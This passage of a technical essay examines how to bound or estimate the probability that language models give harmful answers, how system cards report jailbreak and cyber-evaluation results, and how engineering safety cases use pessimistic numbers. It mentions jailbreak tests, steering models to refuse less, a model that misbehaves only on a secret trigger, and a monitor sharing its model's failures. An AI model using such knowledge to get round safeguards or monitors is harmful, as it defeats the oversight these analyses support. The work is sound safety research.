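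In the last two rows, the search's lower bound is far below the true probability. Harmful answers were common in both cases, and sampling gave a lower bound nearly six million times higher than the search did for bank robbery and about ten trillion times higher for Wi-Fi. So a proved bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ doesn't suggest that the true value is close to it. The bound can also depend heavily on the search settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and explosives, keeping 20 tokens at each step instead of 10 raised it from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. Either the narrower search missed a route to harm or the limit of 10 tokens had cut it off.

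Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful answers they found show that a model can't be certified as safe, but that depends on the failure probability that certification allows. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so we know without finding any harmful answers that the failure probability isn't exactly 0. One of their bounds for Phi-4, at a lower temperature, is 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴, which wouldn't matter even if everyone on Earth sent the prompt every second for a billion years. The bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ does matter at a large enough scale, because if users send that prompt ten million times, the model will give at least four harmful answers on average.

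### Two ends with different promises

For Llama 3.2 3B and explosives, the best available range runs from 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.052. The lower end is proved, given the classifier and the model's settings. The upper end comes from a sampling method that gives too low a value in up to 2.5% of uses. Because the lower end is proved, a tester could allow the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, which would reduce it to about 0.042.

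The search raised only the lower bound, which can refute a claim of safety. A safety case needs an upper bound below the limit. With a limit of 0.001, the verdict is "undecided" both before and after the search.

### A proved upper bound

Nazeri and colleagues don't give a proved upper bound. The one derived here uses the same tree. Every answer is either harmful or harmless, so

failure probability ≤ 1 − total probability of the completed harmless answers found

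In the invented tree, the completed harmless answers have a total probability of 0.931 + 0.028 = 0.959, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is 0.041. This equals the lower bound of 0.012 plus the undecided 0.029, and would be the probability of harm if every undecided branch led to a harmful answer. An unfinished answer can't be counted as harmless, because the next token could always make it harmful.

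For long answers this bound hardly moves. Suppose that at every step the likeliest token has probability 0.95 and five others have 0.01 each, and that every answer the program completes turns out to be harmless. The program starts with the likeliest answer, then completes those that depart from the likeliest token once, then twice, and so on:

| Departures allowed | 14-token answers completed | Upper bound | 128-token answers completed | Upper bound |
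|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.512 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 71 | 0.153 | 641 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2,346 | 0.030 | 203,841 | 0.957 |
| 3 | 47,846 | 0.0042 | about 43 million | 0.887 |

The sampled answers in the test that gave bounds of 0 to 0.052 averaged about 14 tokens, so short stock refusals are the favourable case. Even in that case, a bound of 0.0042 requires nearly 48,000 answers. At 128 tokens, the bound is still 0.887 after 43 million answers.

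Sampling doesn't have this problem, because a random sample represents all the answers the model could have given, including those nobody has seen, while a proof can use only the probability that the program has accounted for. After 641 harmless random answers, the 95% upper bound is 0.0057 whether the answers have 14 tokens or 128.

This also explains why the two proved bounds seem to tighten at such different speeds. Every completed branch narrows the gap between them by its own probability, whether it raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one. A harmful branch with probability 4 × 10⁻⁷ can raise the lower bound from 0 to 4 × 10⁻⁷, which may be high enough to act on, while a harmless branch of the same probability only reduces the upper bound from 1 to 0.9999996. To reduce the upper bound to 0.001, the program has to find harmless branches whose probabilities add up to 99.9%.

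Interval iteration closed its gap on the 21-state chain because all runs pass through the same 21 states, and each update covers every run in a state at once. In a tree of text, each text so far is a separate state, so different texts can't share an update. The tree's growth depends on what *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) calls the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. In the model behind the table it is about 1.3, which still gives around 3 × 10¹⁵ typical answers of 128 tokens. Training a model to be helpful and harmless makes harm rarer, and it also lowers the branching factor, which makes an upper bound easier to prove.

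The bound does work for small models with predictable output. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove a version of it and calculate it with PRISM, the model checker that gave 0.000977 for a probability of one half. PRISM's answer is exact here because a text never returns to an earlier state, so one backward pass is enough. They mainly tested a small model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens and outputs of up to 20 steps. For the version trained on the most data, the average probability of a validly completed plan was between 0.974 and 1, so the average probability of anything else was at most 0.026. For the version trained on the least, the range was 0.128 to 0.991. Five rounds of further exploration on a sample of inputs reduced that version's median undecided probability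 only from 0.929 to 0.919, because the remaining probability was spread over huge numbers of unlikely texts.

Testers can also combine the tree with sampling. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) adds exact probabilities for the branches a search has found to a sampled estimate for the rest. The same split can lower an upper bound. In the table's 14-token case, 71 completed answers leave a probability of 0.153 undecided. The tester can draw 300 answers from the undecided part. If all are harmless, at most 0.0122 of that part is harmful, with 95% confidence, so the overall bound is 0.153 × 0.0122, or about 0.0019. If the tester instead drew 300 ordinary samples and all were harmless, the bound would be 0.0122. The gain almost disappears at 128 tokens, where nearly all the probability is still undecided.

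### What the proof rests on

The lower bound applies to answers that the classifier flags, which may not be harmful. Several flagged answers about Wi-Fi warn that hacking is illegal and then name a common network analysis tool. A keyword list would also miss an answer that explained a dangerous procedure without using the listed words.

These errors are manageable for a lower bound. If the classifier misses a harmful answer, the bound is lower than it could have been but still valid. Answers flagged by mistake make the bound too high, but the search lists the flagged texts with their probabilities, so people can remove the mistakes and add up the rest to get a valid bound. An upper bound is harder to correct, because a harmful answer that the classifier misses makes it too low, and that answer is hidden among thousands of harmless ones that nobody will read.

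The bound also applies only to one exact prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to bypass safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one request but 0.19 for one of its rewordings, about 200,000 times as high. Even a perfect upper bound for the original wording would be of little use to a developer, because users can phrase requests however they like.

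The lower bound also depends on how the program handles the limit of 10 or 20 tokens at each step. The probabilities of the ten most likely tokens add up to less than 1, and many programs rescale them so that they add up to 1. Nazeri and colleagues don't specify whether theirs does. If it doesn't, the total is a sound lower bound for the full model. Rescaling would inflate the probability of an answer a little at every step, and the total could then exceed the full model's true value. For example, if the ten most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.98 at each step, rescaling multiplies the probability of a 128-token answer by 0.98⁻¹²⁸, or about 13. The total would still be a sound lower bound for a model that chooses only among its ten most likely tokens, which is the right quantity if the developer deploys the model that way. Spieker and colleagues don't rescale the probabilities,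 so their total doesn't have this problem.

The temperature has to match too. For Llama 3.2 3B and explosives, the lower bound at temperature 0.2 was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, about a trillion times smaller than at temperature 1.0.

### Estimates without a proof

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt, for which Nazeri and colleagues give a lower bound. They use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one.

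In the invented tree, suppose the unsafe version writes "Sure" and the dangerous instruction with probability 0.3 instead of 0.012. Each such answer counts as 0.012 / 0.3 = 0.04 of a harmful answer. About 30 of 100 samples will be such answers, which gives an estimate of 30 × 0.04 / 100 = 0.012.

The estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴, where 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' estimates are usually close to the true probability but come without a proof, whereas the search's proven lower bound can be millions of times too low.

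An estimate can be wrong without any sign of it in the results. For example, if the unsafe version hardly ever starts with "Well", most runs will miss the 0.005 on that branch. Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, and they left out prompts where those samples contained no harm. Some of their estimates are as small as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to check with 10,000 samples. Reported spreads can also be large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports an estimate of 0.000113 with a spread of ±0.000230 for one version of a related method.

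A developer can get both a point estimate and a sound lower bound from the same run. Importance sampling already requires the original model's probability for each harmful answer sampled, and adding these up, counting each distinct answer once, gives the lower bound with almost no extra computation.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to estimate how likely the worst prompt among the far larger number that users send is to produce a harmful answer. They found that the exponent of this harm probability tends to shrink by the same factor each time the number of prompts is multiplied by a fixed amount. For example, if the worst of 10 prompts typically has a harm probability of 10⁻¹² and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent halves with every hundredfold increase, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 10⁻³. They fit this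 trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000 in tests of misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Proofs about individual prompts could not be extended beyond the test set in this way. But the method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, which is false if attackers adapt. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. The forecasts are point estimates, and Jones and colleagues list uncertainty ranges among future improvements.

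*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the chance that a random input makes a fixed, very small language model choose a particular token. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method 65,536 runs to estimate them. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, did best. The second-best method records the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to values outside those recorded. Both methods beat plain sampling.

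The extrapolation method doesn't need to find an example of a harmful answer. Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, so any search would leave the lower bound at 0, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger phrase could pose the same difficulty for a search.

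Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that step in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that searches often return exactly 0 for the rarest tokens, while the extrapolation method tends to overestimate. Which method is better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Someone checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the extrapolation method, but its estimates aren't upper bounds, because any one of them could still be too low.

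All these methods require access to the model's probabilities or activations, except that of Jones and colleagues, which in its most general form needs only sampled answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also use only the model's replies, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate random prompts by a fixed procedure and estimate in stages the chance that a reply is extremely long. If a tenth of replies pass a first length, a tenth of those pass a longer one and 30% of those pass the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003. An estimate can take as few as 200 replies. The estimates changed substantially with the procedure for generating prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

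## Model cards and system cards: what they print and how readers take it

Most people outside a developer see only the evaluation results printed in a model card or system card, not the raw data. If the card gives a percentage without the number of tests, they can't calculate a range around it.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record that accompanies a released model and breaks down its test results by group and condition. Under the prompt "Approaches to uncertainty and variability", developers should explain how they calculated each figure and its spread, for example by averaging five runs. The paper recommends giving confidence intervals with results "when possible" and putting error bars on charts.

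Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that intervals matter more when results are broken down by group, because each group then gets only some of the tests. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003. If those tests cover 20 groups of 50, the bound for any one group is 0.058.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote two example cards. The first, for a program that detects smiles, gives four error rates by age and gender with 95% bootstrap intervals. Bootstrapping draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates form the interval. This works well when errors are fairly common, as they were here. If the original results contain no errors, neither does any redrawn set, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as it does with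 the normal approximation.

The second example card, for a program that flags toxic comments, lists a score in its metrics section but no method for calculating intervals. The examples in the paper that proposed the standard were therefore already inconsistent about intervals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that standards could prevent misleading cards any time soon.

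### Percentages, counts and adjectives

Developers of frontier models now publish percentages, counts of successful runs and judgements without numbers, often side by side. How much a reader can learn about a result depends on which form the developer used.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence with these figures gives neither a range nor the number of requests. If each request simply passes or fails, a rate of 91.5% requires at least 47 requests. If each model received 47, the 95% Clopper-Pearson range would be about 80% to 98% for Astra and 44% to 74% for Sol. These ranges don't overlap, so even the smallest possible sample would support the claim that Astra refuses more of these requests.

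A claim about how safe Astra is in absolute terms would be much less certain. If 17 of 200 requests got through, the 95% range for the share that gets through would be 5.0% to 13.3%. Someone who sends ten requests drawn at random from the same source would have a 40% to 76% chance of getting at least one answered. None of these ranges accounts for grading errors or for attackers who invent jailbreaks unlike those in the tests.

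OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". In ordinary English "significantly" means "a lot", but in statistics it means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. A tiny improvement can be statistically significant if the sample is large enough, so readers also need to know the size of the improvement.

OpenAI has been more careful about clean test results. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The note advises readers to weigh such results alongside the remaining failures, signs of evaluation awareness, and the limits of monitoring. This is good advice and covers errors that confidence intervals don't, but the note doesn't give an upper bound on the failure rate.

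Anthropic's cards rely more on words for their overall risk judgements. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The executive summary of their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) qualifies a judgement with the phrase "with some uncertainty". The November card for their successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes a summary by the non-profit evaluator METR (2026), which put both its point estimate and its uncertainty into words. METR wrote that it was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

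METR based its view of the model partly on one coding task, and partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. The uncertainty in METR's sentence comes mostly from missing knowledge, so no one could turn it into a confidence interval by finding out the number of trials. METR could still have given a range based on judgement. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the result, so readers are also relying on a negotiated adjective.

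When a report gives the counts, anyone can check the conclusion. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version in 3 of 10. The newer version may well be better, but these twenty attempts don't show it, even though its success rate was twice as high. The 95% ranges are 26% to 88% for the newer version and 7% to 65% for the earlier one, and if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 37% of such comparisons.

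A claim that two models perform about the same also needs a range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September assessment by the security company Irregular, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve evading detection. It gives success rates of 52% and 51% and calls this "essentially unchanged". If each model had made 100 independent attempts, the 95% range for the difference would run from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 15. Narrowing that range to one point either way would take about 19,000 attempts per model.

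### METR's time horizons

METR, by contrast, publishes a wide range with each time horizon, though most people quote only the point estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It isn't how long the model can work by itself, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

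To calculate a horizon, METR first estimates the human time for each task, usually by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then gets six independent runs at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of 3-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. So a horizon of 12 hours is no assurance that anyone could leave the model alone with half a day's work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer.

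METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) stressed that "we mean those error bars". The error bars come from a bootstrap, so they show how much the estimate would change with a different random selection of tasks. The note's author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

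The ranges got wider as models improved. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks, which left few long ones to show where its ability ended. Many of those long tasks also had guessed human completion times instead of measured ones. By May, METR's page warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

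More computing would not have made up for the lack of harder tasks. These are expensive, since timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR added longer tasks for its November report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The rest of the report's title, "and are getting harder to measure", gives a reason for caution about the 27-hour figure.

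### What METR's range leaves out

A bootstrap over tasks treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped that assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Some tasks had only a few successful human attempts, and some had none. Including the resulting random errors in the human times widened the intervals by 14%, which matters little for an interval that already runs from 5 to 66 hours.

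Systematic errors matter far more. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so an estimate of 12 hours would become about 5 or about 28. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its human times are probably too long in one respect, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does it every day.

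ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time, meaning how long the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the error cancels when one horizon is divided by another. For a similar reason, METR says that comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than either horizon alone, since both models attempt the same tasks. The overlapping intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore don't show that the newer model might be no better.

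METR's original method also assumes that difficulty for an AI model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and refits the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost linearly elsewhere. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

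The choice of curve matters even more in forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results and found that they matched the existing data equally well. The 95% credible interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 on a straight-line trend, and July 2028 to March 2032 on a quadratic trend. Each interval assumes that its own curve is correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. A reader who saw only the first would think that 2029 was practically ruled out.

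A time horizon also depends on which tasks are measured. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on METR's scale with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam reconstructed the METR-scale figures from a different index of ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. An interval for the horizon on one set of tasks therefore does not bound the horizon on another.

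Readers often drop the range anyway. In another report in November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration, but not necessarily all of it, to AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reduced this to AI accelerating progress there "by a factor of two", omitting both the range and the distinction between the whole speed-up and the part due to AI. The article also cites MIT Technology Review as saying that people often misinterpret METR's time horizon plot.

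### When the claim is that a model cannot do something

An upper bound on a failure rate supports a claim of safety. Many AI safety arguments instead rest on the claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing, so it doesn't matter much whether it would. That claim needs an upper bound on the model's ability, and a high measured success rate counts against it.

Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards once a model's 50% horizon exceeds 40 hours. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, well under the limit, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could be above it. A safety case here needs the upper end of the interval, which is also the least reliable part because it depends on long tasks, very few of which exist.

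Evidence that a model can do something is much easier to get. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards disabled. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts: 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and no successes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

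If p is the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in one run, the chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹². The one-sided 95% lower bound is the p that makes this 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

For GPT-6 Astra, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.76. This excludes its twelfth run, which stopped because of an infrastructure problem that EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes as unrelated to the test. If that is correct, excluding the run is reasonable. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound to 0.66.

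| Claim | Evidence | One-sided 95% bound on success per run | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra usually solves Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | At least 0.78 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra usually solves it | 11 of 11 completed runs | At least 0.76 | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more often than GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 against 11 of 11 | At least 0.78 and at least 0.76 | Undecided |

A dozen runs are enough for the first two claims, because a lower bound of 0.78 is already alarming and nobody's decision depends on whether the true figure is 0.8 or 0.99. The models do differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

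The bound is for repeated attacks on one network, with no active defenders and with extra starting access that the models got through a setup error. For the share of similarly defended networks the model could break into, AISI has a sample of one, and the 95% lower bound is 0.05. More runs on Zero Energy would not raise this second bound. AISI would have to build more networks, and this one took five months to build.

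If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures would put the upper bound on its chance of success at 0.22 per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.92. To show with 95% confidence that a model has at most a 1% chance of success per run, an evaluator would need 299 runs with no successes. Those runs would cost about $128,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median cost per run, and they would cover only one network and one way of prompting the model.

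METR's November report has a finding of the same type. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If the staff had scored 20 independent designs, up to 14% of such designs could still be useful. That bound applies only to these models with these prompts. Better prompts or tools could raise the rate, so a measured success rate is usually a lower bound on what a model could achieve with more effort.

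A limit observed in an outside evaluation can be exceeded within months. In September, Irregular wrote that the capabilities it saw in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In December, AISI reported that the same model had broken into a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since the targets differed and Zero Energy had the setup error. Irregular's sentence correctly reported what one set of tests had found, but anyone who had read it as an upper bound on the model's ability would have been badly misled.

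### What the EU Code asks for

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that the models they sell there comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter are expected to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, roughly a risk large enough to affect the whole EU market.

The Code lets developers choose the format of a risk estimate, which may be quantitative or qualitative. They may use a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" and a pair of numerical ranges, one for the probability and one for the damage in euros. Either could satisfy this part of the Code, but a regulator could compare only the ranges with a numerical limit.

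To account for uncertainty, the Code requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of limits in their assessments, such as tests that failed to draw out a model's full ability, and of the chance that users get around the safeguards. Guarded acceptance in measurement practice uses a similar margin, but an inspector calculates it from a stated uncertainty. The Code prescribes no formula, so a developer who reports "moderate" can also describe the margin in words, and an outsider cannot check whether it was wide enough.

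### How readers take ranges and words

A developer might worry that printing a range will make readers trust a result less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

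People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed in words or numbers. Trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the caveat was verbal. The fear of losing trust therefore has some basis, but it applies better to the verbal caveats many cards already use. On this evidence, "with some uncertainty" reduces trust in a developer more than an interval would and gives the reader less information.

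Readers can also misread a probability when it is given only in words. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed scale in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probabilities the words conveyed. People gave answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they had access to its table of definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their answers closer to the definitions than the table did.

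Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and again interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words.

Readers tend to take probability words as closer to 50% than the writer meant, so a very small risk sounds larger and a very likely harm sounds less likely. System cards usually don't define these words on a fixed scale, so even a careful reader can't look up what they mean. When METR wrote that full automation of AI research was "unlikely", it could have meant 30% or 3%. A company deciding how closely to monitor its models might act differently on those two numbers.

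These experiments are only a limited guide to how people read system cards. The participants were mostly members of the public reading a sentence or a short article about familiar subjects, while a card's most important readers are regulators, customers and other researchers. Readers can also trust a number without understanding it. Lytsy and colleagues' review found that trained readers often misread confidence intervals, so a developer who prints one should add a sentence explaining what it covers.

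None of this takes much space. For Zero Energy, a card could say, "12 successes in 12 runs; 95% lower bound 78% per run; one network; safeguards off." For the judgement about automating research, METR could write "unlikely (5% to 20%, our judgement)", or whatever range its staff believe. Readers could later check a record of such ranges against what happened, which they can't do with the word "unlikely" alone.

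## Engineering safety cases: the argument for one pessimistic number

Engineers who assess software for nuclear plants, aircraft and vehicles have a good argument against publishing ranges. A regulator must decide whether a system may go into service, and one number is enough for that if any error in it makes the system look worse than it is.

The number is usually the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that a system fails on a single occasion when it is needed. A reactor's protection system, for example, faces a demand whenever conditions require it to shut the reactor down. Engineers rarely know the pfd, so they assign probabilities to several possible values and often report only the mean. Strigini and Wright (2014) report in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* that guidance for nuclear risk assessment specifies the mean for most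 regulatory uses.

### Why the mean errs on the safe side

Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a protection system has no faults, and therefore a pfd of 0. They assign the remaining 1% probability to a serious design fault that would make the system fail on one demand in ten. The mean pfd is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Given what the engineers believe, the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.001, and a range would add nothing. It might even do harm, because the possible values run from 0 to 0.1, and a regulator who looked only at the upper end would reject a system that is almost certainly perfect. Strigini and Wright point out that the problem is general, because complex systems sometimes turn out to be terrible. The first Ariane 5 rocket had a design fault that made its failure certain, so an upper end that allows for such faults is often close to 1 for a new design.

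The mean is less accurate over many demands, but the error is in the safe direction. If the pfd were 0.001, the system would survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Given the engineers' beliefs, the chance of survival is 99%, since a perfect system always survives and a faulty one almost never does.

The case of two demands shows why. If the pfd is q, the chance of surviving both is (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q + q². Averaging over the possible values of q gives the same 1 − 2q part as using the mean, but the average of q² is always at least the square of the mean. In the example, the average of q² is 0.0001 and the square of the mean is 0.000001. The same holds for any number of demands t, because the curve (1 − q)ᵗ bends upwards and the average of such a curve is never below its value at the mean (Jensen's inequality).

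Strigini and Wright also give a limit on the other side. Surviving t demands can't be more likely than surviving one, so if the mean is m,

(1 − m)ᵗ ≤ chance of surviving t demands ≤ 1 − m

If a regulator knows only that the mean probability of failure per demand is 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands could be anywhere from 0.1% to 63%.

Using the mean pfd errs on the safe side only if demands are independent, the pfd stays the same, the first failure is what matters, and only one number is uncertain. The last condition is often false. Suppose a plant has two protection channels and is in danger only if both fail. If each has a mean pfd of 0.001, an engineer might multiply the two and get one in a million. But if both channels run the same software, they share any design fault. If the chance of a fault is 0.01 and each channel with the fault has a pfd of 0.1, the chance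 that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times the engineer's figure. Strigini and Wright proved that for two parallel channels the means are sure to be pessimistic only when the chance of survival is below about 60%, which no safety engineer would accept. An AI developer who multiplies a language model's average failure rate by that of a monitor built on the same model risks the same mistake.

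### What the mean hides

Strigini and Wright compare two systems over 1,000 demands. Engineers know the first system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) almost exactly. It is 0.0001, which gives the system a 90.5% chance of surviving all 1,000 demands. The second system has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of failing on every demand, so its mean pfd is 0.01 and its chance of survival is 99%. Its mean pfd is a hundred times higher than the first system's, but it is about ten times less likely to fail during the 1,000 demands.

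For a given mean, spreading belief more widely raises the predicted chance of survival. Strigini and Wright imagine a developer and a regulator who have agreed on a mean pfd. The regulator then asks for a wider interval around it, to be careful, but this makes the long-run prediction more optimistic. Strigini and Wright found the same error in a handbook for nuclear risk assessment, which treats larger variances as conservative.

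The mean also doesn't show how much a few tests could change the estimate. A system with a pfd of 0.1 would get through 50 demands without a failure only about 0.5% of the time, so after 50 such demands the engineers in the first example should almost stop believing in the design fault. Their mean falls from 0.001 to about 0.000005. Engineers who were certain that the pfd was exactly 0.001 would have reported the same mean before the tests, but they would learn nothing from the same 50 demands.

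### Doubt about the argument itself

The other argument for a pessimistic number is that the safety case may be wrong. A team may claim a tiny pfd and be 99% sure of it, but the remaining 1% of doubt can add far more to the overall probability of failure than the claimed pfd does.

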